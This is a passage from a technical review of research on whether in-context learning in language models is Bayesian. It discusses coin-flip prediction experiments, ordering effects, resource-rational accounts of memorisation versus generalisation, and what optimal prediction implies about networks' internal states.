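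They also measured how much the share of ones varied between continuations, which reflects the remaining uncertainty about the coin. Under any ordinary prior, this spread should roughly halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's spread was also too small after few flips and too large after many. A strong prior close to the true bias could explain the small early spread but would make the large later spread even harder to explain.

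### Does failing the test rule out Bayesian inference?

Falck and colleagues found evidence against the hypothesis that these models predict such lists exactly as an exchangeable Bayesian predictor would. But they went too far in concluding that they had falsified the broader hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

A predictor can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still violate the martingale property if its hypotheses allow order to matter. This happens with the dealer who swaps between an 80% coin and a 20% coin with probability 0.1 before each flip. If the 80% coin was in use on the last flip with probability 0.8, the probability of heads is 0.644 on the next flip and 0.615 on the one after, because another swap may come in between. The martingale property requires these probabilities to be equal. Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning also relies on a source in which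 order matters, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge.

It may be reasonable for a model of ordinary text not to assume that a list is exchangeable. Lists of numbers often have trends, and somebody may have invented a list of coin flips. The prompts described the data as independent and identically distributed, which weakens this defence but doesn't remove it, since people sometimes describe data this way when it isn't true.

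Small errors also accumulate when a model's output becomes its input. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues noted this problem and concentrated on short continuations because of it.

A model with a constant error can pass the test on short continuations and fail it on long ones. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips, half of them heads, and always gives heads a probability 5 percentage points higher than the exact Bayesian predictor would. This raises its average loss by only about 0.007 bits per flip. Over 25 generated flips, the second half would contain about 1 percentage point more heads than the first, but chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 3 points across 200 continuations. Over 100 generated flips, the difference would be about 2.5 points,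 while chance alone could produce only 1.4. So a model may do well on short continuations partly because the test is weak, and a model that does badly on long ones may still be very close to Bayesian.

One safeguard is to try out a diagnostic on a network whose correct predictions are known. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, trained a transformer on coins with a uniform prior, so its prediction should be (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). Their method estimates the remaining uncertainty about the coin from how much the predictions move. If Δₖ is the change in the prediction after flip k, the variance of the implied posterior after n flips is approximately

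(1/n²) Σ k²Δₖ², summed over the n flips

Under the correct rule, Δₖ is the k-th outcome minus the previous prediction, divided by k + 2. Multiplying by k roughly cancels the division, and the result is used to estimate the variance of a single flip. For a fair coin after 200 flips, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.035, matching the exact answer. For the trained transformer, the estimated posterior closely matched the exact one.

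They also checked that the transformer was consistent with the conditions their method needs, which are weaker than the martingale property. The weaker conditions matter because they report that earlier studies found violations of the martingale property in TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables, even though its designers trained it on exchangeable data specifically to approximate a Bayesian predictor. A violation by a general language model is therefore weak evidence about how close that model is to Bayesian.

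Failing a test can still matter in practice. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have been treated and a language model generates the other 50 to help decide whether to stop early. The patients are exchangeable by design. If the share of cures drifts as the model generates more patients, the decision may depend on how many it generates, whatever the reason for the drift.

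### Predictions after each coin flip

Feeding a model real flips and reading its prediction after each one keeps errors from accumulating. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, did this with open models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Before any flips, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, typically gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

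They attribute most of the deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updating, but their own fits make this doubtful. They gave the models 100 flips from a coin that switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, and fitted a rule that keeps running totals of heads and tails but multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new flip. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1, whereas the fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

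With this rule, the totals can never add up to more than about 1/(1 − γ) flips, which is about 11 for the model with the longest memory and fewer than two for the one with the shortest. With the γ of 0.88 found for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the rule's estimate for a fair coin that never changed would typically be off by about 13 percentage points after 100 flips, compared with 5 for the Bayesian predictor. A poor prior can't explain an error like that, because a prior's influence fades as flips accumulate. But the coin in this experiment did change, so some forgetting was justified.

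The discounted rule also has the martingale property, for the same reason as the predictor that moves a fifth of the way towards each outcome. So a model could pass both of Falck and colleagues' checks even if its predictions in effect depended on only a handful of recent flips.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, giving them evidence one message at a time. In the coin task, each model saw 100 flips from a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of small models often moved too little, and those of larger models often moved too far, towards 0 or 1.

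The wording of the question may explain part of the larger models' behaviour. Samanta and colleagues prompted the model to "predict the next flip" with a single letter, and used the probability of that letter as the estimate. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always answering "heads" is right 75% of the time, while answering "heads" at random 75% of the time is right only 62.5% of the time. A model trained to give the best answer should therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads", even if it represents the bias correctly.

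Another task tested separately whether a model could infer a hidden fact and whether it could use that fact. The prompt described four types of film viewer by their average rating of each film. The model saw 50 ratings by one viewer, then gave probabilities for the viewer's type and for their rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues compared these with the exact Bayesian answers using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 47 percentage points for the viewer's type but rose from 37 to 66 for the rating. For Llama, it fell from 61 to 45 for the type and rose from 28 to 53 for the rating.

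The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian predictor, which used the full distribution of ratings for each type rather than just the averages. That doesn't explain why the gap in the ratings grew with model size, but best-guess answering could. If the Bayesian predictor gives the most likely rating a probability of 40%, a model that puts all its probability on that rating is 60 percentage points away.

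### How the evidence and the question are put

Samanta and colleagues also varied how many flips they put in each message to the smallest Qwen model. Its average error was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten, and 18 with all 100 in a single message. The evidence was the same each time, so a substantial part of the measured error came from the format.

Instruction tuning is a further complication because the proof that training favours the Bayesian predictor covers training on prediction, and instruction tuning comes afterwards with a different objective. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models that Falck and colleagues tested, generally did worst. But the effect varies between models. Among the pairs of base and instruction-tuned models for which Gupta and colleagues fitted γ, the instruction-tuned version had a shorter memory for Llama 3.1 (γ of 0.47,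 down from 0.88) and Gemma 2 (0.31, down from 0.49), but a longer one for Mistral (0.91, up from 0.69).

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the form of the evidence with a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. Under a uniform prior, one head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both lead to a prediction of 0.5, but one more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 and the second to only 0.51. They therefore measured how firm a model's prediction was by giving the model new evidence.

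Suppose a model has seen n flips with a share π of heads and then sees m more with a share κ. If its prior has mean μ₀ and counts for as much as w₀ flips (as a prior in the standard Beta family does), it should give heads

(w₀μ₀ + nπ + mκ) / (w₀ + n + m)

Whatever the prior, changing π moves this prediction n/m times as far as changing κ by the same amount. Li and colleagues could therefore vary both shares and calculate how many new flips the old evidence counted as in the model's predictions. If there were 64 old flips, they should count as 64 new ones.

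The tests covered nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the 64 flips one by one, those flips were worth between 20 and 53 new flips. When it gave only the totals, they were worth between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The results also depended on the question. When the prompt stated the coin's probability of heads, no amount of evidence changed one model's estimate of the number of heads in the next 100 flips. When the question was the probability of heads on the next flip, the same statement was worth 54 flips.

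The totals were worth 151 flips to Qwen3.8-27B, while the full list was worth only 38. A sensible Bayesian predictor might discount a reported total because it may be wrong, but that could explain only values below 64, not why the totals counted for more than the full list.

### Averaging over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models give different predictions for different orderings of the same examples, and ask how much this costs. Let b be the exact Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction for ordering g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over orderings. Then

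average of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J

J is the average extra loss from using a single ordering instead of the average prediction over orderings, and it is never negative. Suppose the Bayesian predictor assigns heads a probability of 0.7, and the model assigns it 0.6 under one ordering and 0.8 under the other. The model's average prediction matches the Bayesian one, so the first term is zero, but J is about 0.036 bits.

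This identity holds for any predictor, as does Wakayama and Suzuki's split of the risk, so how close a model is to the Bayesian predictor has to be measured. For Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap on single orderings of 256 coin flips was 0.020 and 0.011 bits, respectively. Averaging over orderings brought the predictions to within about 0.002 and 0.001 bits of the Bayesian ones.

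After 256 flips, most sensible methods give similar predictions, so Chlon and colleagues also tested shorter sequences. After four flips, the 7-billion-parameter model's averaged prediction was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian one and much further from the observed share of heads. This supports Bayesian prediction over simple counting. The Bayesian rule for a uniform prior, which adds one head and one tail to the counts, matched the model nearly as well.

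They traced the effect of order to positional encodings, which Müller and colleagues had left out of their network. Small transformers trained without these encodings gave the same prediction for every ordering. In a Qwen model, restarting the position numbers for each example cut the variance between orderings by a factor of 21 but slightly raised the loss. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) proves that, as a list gets longer, the spread between orderings stays bounded if the effect of swapping neighbouring items falls off quickly enough along the list, and otherwise keeps growing.

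"Bayesian in expectation" describes a predictor that averages over orderings of the examples, which users seldom run. They usually supply the examples in one order and get the prediction for that order. Averaging helps if the user can run the model several times and the order is irrelevant, but the benefit may be small. On a general knowledge test, averaging over 16 orderings improved the log loss by 0.002 and barely changed accuracy. Of the 359 questions that the averaged predictions got wrong, the model got 319 wrong under every ordering tried.

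The argument works as a reply to Falck and colleagues when a model predicts data it is given, because the expected harm from a violation is then no larger than the gap in log loss. It doesn't help when a model generates its own data, as in the drug trial. If a model overstates the probability of heads by 5 percentage points, its log loss on real flips is barely higher, but its simulated flips drift.

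### Reasoning, tools and Bayesian teaching

Most of these experiments required an immediate answer, but current models often write out intermediate steps first, which changes the results. When Li and colleagues let three of the open models reason before answering, the models wrote down the counts, added the new flips and answered from the total. The 64 old flips then counted as much as 58 to 67 new ones in either form.

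Li and colleagues also tested three recent proprietary models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 both treated the 64 flips as about 64 flips' worth of evidence, whether they were listed or totalled. GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. These results can't be compared directly with the immediate answers of the open models, because reasoning can't be switched off in Claude Opus 5.5 and the replies don't show how any of the three models reached its answer.

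*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) avoids the problem of an unknown prior by supplying one. The models must identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments, using invented protein classes that can't have appeared in training. Because the prior and likelihood are fixed, the researchers can compute the exact posterior after each result. They also check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. For example, if a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two mutually exclusive outcomes, someone betting at those probabilities would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that can return at most 1.

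Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact posteriors and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no formula. This shows that current models can apply Bayes' rule when they work through a problem. It does not show that in-context learning is Bayesian, because a model may calculate a posterior correctly in writing even though its immediate predictions from the same evidence are not Bayesian.

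Further training may improve the immediate predictions. Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, fine-tuned language models on the answers of a Bayesian assistant that makes recommendations to a user. Early in a conversation, there may not be enough evidence to infer which option the user wants, but the Bayesian assistant's answer is always the best one given the evidence so far. According to Samanta and colleagues, this training improved the models' recommendations, but the evaluation focused on whether the models made the same choices as the assistant. Agreement on choices doesn't show that the probabilities are right, because a model that gives an option a probability of 0.51 can make the same choice as one that gives it 0.99.

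Falck and colleagues instead fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 simulated sequences of flips from coins with random biases, and separately on simulated patient records. The fine-tuned models could follow the martingale property more closely, but still failed some of the checks.

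## Optimality under limited computation, data and capacity

With enough training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformers predicted like ridge regression, although the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss. This behaviour can be optimal only given some limit on the network or its training. Computer scientists and psychologists had already defined the best use of limited resources.

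### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it has observed. An agent function f specifies an action for every sequence of observations, and V(f, E) is its expected score over a set of environments E. The perfectly rational agent has the function

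f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f

No chess computer can implement this function, because it can't find the best move before its clock runs out. A program that searched every continuation would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian therefore optimise over programs. If L_M is the set of programs that a machine M can run, the bounded-optimal program is

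l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. A tiny share of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules. Any program that does is bounded-optimal, even if it often loses.

Which program is best depends on the machine. Suppose an agent can use any of three methods, which take two, five and seven seconds and give decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of six seconds, the best program runs the five-second method. On a machine twice as fast, the best program runs the seven-second method, which now takes 3.5 seconds.

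For a neural network, the architecture corresponds to the machine and each setting of the weights to a program. A bounded-optimal transformer has the weights with the lowest expected loss that its architecture allows, however hard those weights are to find. So if Raventós and colleagues' transformer could represent the memorising estimator, ridge regression was not bounded-optimal on its training tasks. We could then call its behaviour optimal only by taking into account the limits of training as well as those of the architecture.

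### Charging for computation

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. Anderson's rational analysis assumes as little as possible about the limits of the mind, so it can't explain the errors that those limits cause. For a single decision, the formula in *Resource-rational analysis* selects the mental procedure, or heuristic, with the best result after subtracting its cost:

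h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }, over all heuristics h in H_B

H_B is the set of heuristics that a brain B can carry out, and u measures how good the result is. The cost depends on the time and other resources that the heuristic uses. Suppose a quick guess takes one second and earns 8 points on average, while a careful calculation takes five seconds and earns 10. If the cost is one point per second, guessing is better, with a net score of 7 compared with 5 for calculating. If the cost is 0.2 points per second, calculating is better, with a net score of 9 compared with 7.8 for guessing.

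Lieder and Griffiths complain that psychologists often use the phrase "bounded rationality" loosely, attributing an error to limited resources without saying which resource is limited or how the limit produces the error. Infinitely many mechanisms fit such a claim. A resource-rational account has to specify the limits and then derive the behaviour from them.

For example, suppose a network can use only the last four flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If three of them were heads, its best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67, even if nearly all of a thousand earlier flips were tails. The memory limit explains that error, but it would not explain an estimate of 0.9. Attributing that estimate to another limit would explain it only if the limit were specified.

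### Why a network might generalise first and memorise later

Wurgaft and colleagues build an account of this kind for in-context learning, to explain both the task-diversity threshold and transient generalisation, which Panwar and colleagues had seen in regression. In transient generalisation, a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks first does well on new tasks, then gets worse at them with more training as it comes to resemble the memorising predictor.

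They trained small transformers in three settings:

| Setting | What the network predicts | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The type of the next ball drawn from an urn | Averages over the training urns, giving more weight to those that fit the draws so far | Counts each type so far and adds one to each count |
| Linear regression | The target for a new input | Averages over the training coefficients in the same way | Ridge regression |
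| Classification | The label of a noisy copy of an item shown earlier in the sequence | Recalls the label from training and ignores the sequence | Copies the labels of similar items in the sequence |

Their model of the network mixes the two predictors, M and G:

prediction = p_M × M + (1 − p_M) × G

They treat training itself as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, so p_M is the posterior probability of M after training. It equals 1/(1 + e^−η), where η is the log odds of M against G:

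η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is than G's on the training tasks. For an ideal learner, the evidence for M would grow in proportion to N. Networks use their data less efficiently, so the evidence grows more slowly. Wurgaft and colleagues derive growth of N^(1−α) from the fact that a network's loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training. The constant γ sets the overall strength of the evidence.

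The last term is the penalty for complexity. They give each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. ΔK^β stands for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), which is usually positive because M has to store every training task.

Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.02 and the complexity term is 4. The two predictors have equal weight when 0.02√N = 4, which gives N = 40,000. At 10,000 steps η is −2, so M has a weight of 0.12, which rises to 0.98 by 160,000 steps. The earlier pair of coin predictors gave heads a probability of 0.80 (memorising) and 0.92 (generalising) after ten heads in a row. Mixing them with these weights would give 0.90 at 10,000 steps, 0.86 at 40,000 and 0.80 at 160,000.

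If ΔL were 0.01, the switch would come at 160,000 steps instead of 40,000. Adding tasks lowers ΔL because M and G become more alike, and it raises the complexity term because M has more to store. The switch can therefore move beyond the end of any practical training run. On this account, the task-diversity threshold depends partly on how long the network is trained.

Sublinear learning matters a great deal here. With α = 0, the same network would switch after 200 steps.

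The model is not fully Bayesian, because the weight p_M stays fixed once training ends. A full Bayesian average would keep updating p_M within each sequence, since a sequence from an unfamiliar task is evidence against M. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model to sequences from the training tasks, so the fits don't show how much weight a network gives to M on new tasks.

### How well the formula fits

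Wurgaft and colleagues mapped the network's behaviour for each combination of setting, sequence length, task dimension and network width. Each map covers 11 training runs, with 4 to 4,096 tasks, at many points in training. They fitted α, β and γ to the network's predictions in 80% of these conditions and held out the rest.

The formula fit very closely across 72 maps, with averages of 0.97 for R² in regression, 0.92 for agreement in classification, and 0.97 for rank correlation in urns. The weight p_M also had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with a measure of whether the network's predictions were nearer to M's or to G's, although the formula was not fitted to that measure. An earlier method fits a separate mixing weight in every condition, which takes over 900 numbers for many of these maps. The formula takes three numbers, fitted separately for each map, or 216 across all 72.

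The fitted β fell exponentially as the network's feed-forward layers got wider, and wider networks memorised more. This suggests that the penalty on complexity is weaker in larger networks. But the formula doesn't specify β for a given width, so it describes this trend without predicting it.

Wurgaft and colleagues drew three predictions from the formula. The first was that the network should move from G towards M along an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and it did. The movement continued even with many tasks. The regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues present this as refuting Raventós and colleagues, who had reported that above the threshold extra training brings the network closer to ridge regression. That observation still holds, but it no longer implies that the network would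 never memorise however long it trained.

The test of the predicted abrupt change near the switch was weaker, because abruptness was measured on S-shaped curves fitted to the data, and any such curve changes quickly near its middle.

The most informative prediction was that the time to the switch should grow faster than the number of tasks. To test it, Wurgaft and colleagues trained one urn network on 256 tasks for 2 million steps and another on 512 tasks for 10 million, lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) during training. The time did grow faster than the number of tasks, but the last two switches came later than the formula predicted, which they attributed to the lowered learning rate losing its effect in long runs.

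### Other accounts of the trade-off

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025) found the same pattern in two-layer transformers. When the networks were trained on 16 to 128 regression tasks, their error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising predictor. With 362 tasks or more, the networks kept predicting like ridge regression.

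They also looked for the main directions in which predictions varied across all their networks and stages of training. The second most important direction ran roughly from the memorising predictor to ridge regression, although the analysis used no information about either. This independently supports describing the networks with two strategies. However, the top two directions together captured only 27.5% of the variation, so they miss much of what changed in training.

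Their explanation uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. After n samples, the log odds of the memorising solution are approximately

nΔL − Δλ log n

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, which roughly counts the parameters a solution effectively uses. Carroll and colleagues estimated it by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from their trained values. The estimate for memorising networks grew with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transient generalisation began, as the explanation requires. It then stopped growing above 32 tasks, which they had not expected. They suspect the trained networks only partly reach the memorising solution.

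The penalty in this formula grows slowly with the data, while the penalty in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula stays fixed, so the two give different predictions. If ΔL is 0.02 and Δλ is 10, the switch comes at about 4,200 samples, and halving ΔL moves it to about 9,100, slightly more than double. With the other formula and α = 0.5, halving ΔL delayed the switch fourfold. An experiment that varied only ΔL might distinguish the two formulas if Carroll and colleagues' n could be converted into steps of ordinary training, but n counts samples for a Bayesian learner, and nobody knows how to convert it. Carroll and colleagues use their formula only for qualitative predictions.

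One of those predictions is that every network should eventually memorise, because nΔL outgrows any multiple of log n as n increases. Carroll and colleagues' networks above the threshold did not memorise. They may lack capacity or have trained for too short a time, or ordinary training may differ from Bayesian inference in a way that matters here. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open.

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, get a preference for simplicity from the training loss itself. Imagine sending somebody a dataset one item at a time. At each step, both sides fit the same model to the items so far and use it to encode the next one. The total length of the message in bits is

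Σ −log₂ pᵢ(dᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the model after i items and dᵢ₊₁ is the next item. This is exactly a network's log loss on the sequence. A short message requires good predictions from few items, which favours simple models that don't chase noise.

They tested this by training the same kind of transformer either to predict the next item or to reproduce one already in its context. Given 15 noisy points from a curve, the network trained to reproduce items fitted high-degree polynomials, while the one trained to predict the next item stayed closer to the true curve. With many points, the two predicted new items equally well.

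Wurgaft and colleagues cite this work as reaching a conclusion similar to theirs, but the two papers are about the simplicity of different things. Elmoznino and colleagues consider the model that a network infers within a sequence, such as a straight line instead of a cubic. Transient generalisation depends on the complexity of the strategy that training builds into the weights. Elmoznino and colleagues' argument explains why in-context learning resists overfitting to a few examples, but not why a network would prefer ridge regression to memorising, because the memorising predictor gives the shortest messages on average over the training tasks.

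They also found that in-context learning can underfit. On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, a network trained from scratch on each dataset overtook in-context learning once there were enough examples. They point out that training from scratch can run as long as necessary, while a transformer has one pass through a fixed number of layers.

### Depth as a limit on inference

In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) treat a fixed number of layers as an exact limit on how much information a network can collect about the current task. In their transformers, each layer computes d numbers from every example and averages them over the examples. These averages are the network's only information about the task, so a network with L layers has dL numbers to work from. Raj and Reddy ask whether a network should collect, for example, eight averages in one layer or one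 in each of eight layers.

Extra layers help only if the result of one average changes which average is worth taking next. With a normal prior over regression coefficients, the result never changes this. Suppose a coefficient has a prior variance of 1 and a measurement of it has a noise variance of 0.25. The remaining variance is 0.2 whether the measurement comes out at 0 or at 3. The best measurements therefore don't depend on earlier results, so a single layer can make them all as well as many layers could.

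Raj and Reddy then constructed a prior for which depth should help. It uses a binary tree with eight levels and 255 branching points, each with its own coefficient. Each task is a path from the root to a leaf, and only the coefficients along that path are nonzero. The sign of each one determines which branch comes next. A network with several layers can measure the first coefficient and use its sign to choose which coefficient to measure next. A one-layer network has to choose its measurements without knowing the path. It can measure all the coefficients on a level together, but that mixes one useful signal with the noise from every other branch. In the setting they studied, noise should stop the one-layer method at a depth of about 2.8 levels, compared with 5.6 for the adaptive method.

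The trained networks largely behaved as the theory predicts. With a normal prior, depth made almost no difference. With the tree prior, one-layer networks with feed-forward blocks matched the best non-adaptive strategy that Raj and Reddy could find, and multi-layer networks did better. To check that the deeper networks were adapting, Raj and Reddy took the settings that determine what each layer measures on one path and inserted them while the network was processing another. The loss rose sharply when the two paths separated near the root and the swap was in an early layer, but hardly changed when the paths were close together or the swap was in a late layer.

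However, the deep networks still did worse than the simple adaptive strategy, which uses the same budget. Raj and Reddy ruled out a shortage of examples and undersized feed-forward blocks as explanations. The budget can't explain the shortfall either, since they had fixed it beforehand. These networks are better than any known non-adaptive strategy but are not optimal within their constraint.

### Can a fitted constraint fail?

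Wurgaft and colleagues have more freedom because their main constraint, the penalty for complexity, depends on the length of the shortest program for a predictor, which no computer can calculate in general. As a substitute, they compressed the Python code for each predictor, along with any data it needs (such as a table of the training urns), using four file-compression programs, and kept the smallest result. They left out the standard software library that the code relies on, so an operation that takes one line of Python counts as simple even if it is hard for a transformer to learn.

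The formula fit poorly for classification with 16-dimensional items. When there are few tasks, the two predictors compress to about the same size, so the formula did not strongly favour either one, but the transformers clearly memorised. In those three conditions only, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five, and the fit became good. They disclose this openly, but adjustments like this make people distrust explanations of this type, because the only reason for the factor of five is the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

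Even without such repairs, the predictions depend heavily on β, which sets the weight of the complexity penalty and is fitted to the network's behaviour. The file sizes give the penalty only its general shape. Suppose the memorising program is 10,000 bits longer than the generalising one. If those bits counted in full (β = 1), the switch in the earlier example would come after about 120 billion steps instead of 40,000.

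Using only two strategies also shields the account from some possible failures. Early in training, neither predictor nor any mixture of them describes the network well, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply the formula only once the best possible mixture fits closely enough. This is reasonable for studying how a network divides its weight between two strategies, but it can't reveal whether a third was in use during the earlier stage. They expect that a task with more strategies, such as predicting Markov chains, would need more predictors in the model.

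They answer the charge that the formula could fit anything by pointing out that it also works on held-out conditions and needs all three parameters. Removing α makes the predictor memorise much too quickly, and removing β makes it penalise complexity far too heavily. The held-out conditions are the better evidence, because removing a parameter can hardly improve a fit. But they are not very different from the fitted conditions, since a held-out condition can be one checkpoint in a training run whose other checkpoints were used to set the parameters. The ablations also don't show whether a cruder measure than compressed file size, such as the number of tasks, would work just as well.

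The charge is still too strong. As long as M has the lower training loss and α is below 1, the formula implies that the weight on M can only rise during training, whatever the parameter values. A network that memorised first and generalised later would contradict the formula. Networks do this on some other problems, such as modular arithmetic, where researchers call it grokking. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their own trade-off doesn't cover such cases, because the network moves to a simpler solution.

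A harder test would be to fit the parameters on one group of runs and use them to predict another. If α is 0.5 and the complexity term stays the same, but halving ΔL delays the switch from 40,000 steps to only 80,000, the formula is wrong. Fitting a new α to the second run would hide this error.

The formula predicts that the weight on M will approach 1 with enough training, but at a constant learning rate it levelled off well before reaching 1. Gradually lowering the rate prevented this in some runs. In regression, it worked when the rate was first warmed up over 500 steps but failed when the warmup took 5,000, a difference the formula does not explain.

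## What optimal prediction implies about internal states

Matching the Bayesian predictor's outputs also constrains a network's internal states. Suppose a recurrent network is predicting coin flips, and two histories leave its memory in the same state. The memory state is its only information about the past, so if the same flips follow both histories, the network will make the same predictions from then on. If the Bayesian predictor's predictions for the two histories differ at any later point, the network must differ from the Bayesian predictor on at least one of them.

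Two histories can lead to the same next prediction but different later ones. With a uniform prior, one head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 lead to the same prediction for the next flip, but to different predictions after another head. A network that had the same memory state after both histories could predict the next flip optimally in both cases, but not the one after. An optimal recurrent network must therefore have different memory states for any two histories that lead to different predictions, either now or after the same further observations, so its memory state is a sufficient statistic.

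The argument doesn't show that the statistic is minimal. It applies equally to a network that stores every flip in order and one that stores only the counts. It also doesn't show that a linear function can recover the statistic. A network could store seven heads and three tails as the single number 2⁷ × 3³ = 3,456, which determines both counts, but no linear function of that number gives the count of heads in general. The network could also spread the statistic over many units, or hold two copies, one that researchers can find and another that it uses to compute its predictions.

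The argument also assumes that the network's predictions are exactly optimal. After 1,000 flips, the optimal predictions for 500 heads and 501 heads differ by only 0.001, so a network that didn't distinguish the two counts would predict almost as well.

### Looking back instead of remembering

A transformer keeps its whole input available, so no single position has to summarise the past. Because the whole input is always a sufficient statistic, optimal prediction by a transformer implies only that the information is somewhere in the network, which was already true before training.

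*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can make optimal next-token predictions even when its final-layer state is not a sufficient statistic for the rest of the sequence. The proof uses a source that produces only two sequences, ACA and BCB, equally often. The second letter is always C, so an ideal predictor can have the same final-layer state after A as after B. That shared state doesn't determine the third letter, but the predictor can still get it right by looking back at the first. The first letter is still in the lower layers at its own position, because it enters the network there. But if the sequences are ACCA and BCCB, no layer at the first C has to record which letter came before it.

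Training a network to predict several future letters separately doesn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues' second example has four equally likely sequences: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B, so the separate predictions are the same in both cases, even though the letters match after D and differ after S.

An additional training objective can force the transformer to form a summary. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) also trains the transformer so that a second, small network can predict its next final-layer state from the current state and the next token. The paper proves that if both objectives reach their optimum, each final-layer state is a sufficient statistic. In the ACA example, the states after AC and BC must differ because different letters follow.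 The small network sees the same token, C, in both cases, so it can predict the two states only if the states after A and B already differ. Ordinary language-model training includes no such objective.

### Simulating the Bayesian predictor

The argument does apply to recurrent networks. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how closely such networks resemble Bayes-optimal agents. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. In each prediction task, the network forecast 20 draws from a source with hidden parameters. Three tasks used coins with different priors, three used a source with three possible outcomes, and four used exponential or normal distributions. In each bandit task, the network chose 20 times between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. It had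 to weigh learning more about both machines against playing the one that looked better.

The researchers trained ten networks per task. For prediction tasks, they measured the KL divergence from the Bayesian predictor, summed over the 20 steps. For bandit tasks, they compared rewards, since different choices can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal solutions. The ten networks behaved differently early in training but converged on the same optimal behaviour, though they learned some parts of an episode sooner than others. Feed-forward networks that saw only the last few observations did much worse. A longer window almost closed the gap on some tasks but not on others.

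To compare the computations themselves, Mikulik and colleagues treated both the network and the optimal solution as state machines. A state machine has a rule g that gives the next state and a rule f that gives the output, each based on the current input x and state s. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a function φ from N's states to M's states such that

φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s)) and f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s))

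Anyone watching N run could translate each of its states into a state of M, and the translation would stay correct at every step.

Suppose N stores the flips in order and M stores only the counts. Then M simulates N, because φ can count the heads and tails in N's record. N does not simulate M, because the sequences "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" put M in the same state but N in two different states, and a function can't map one state to two.

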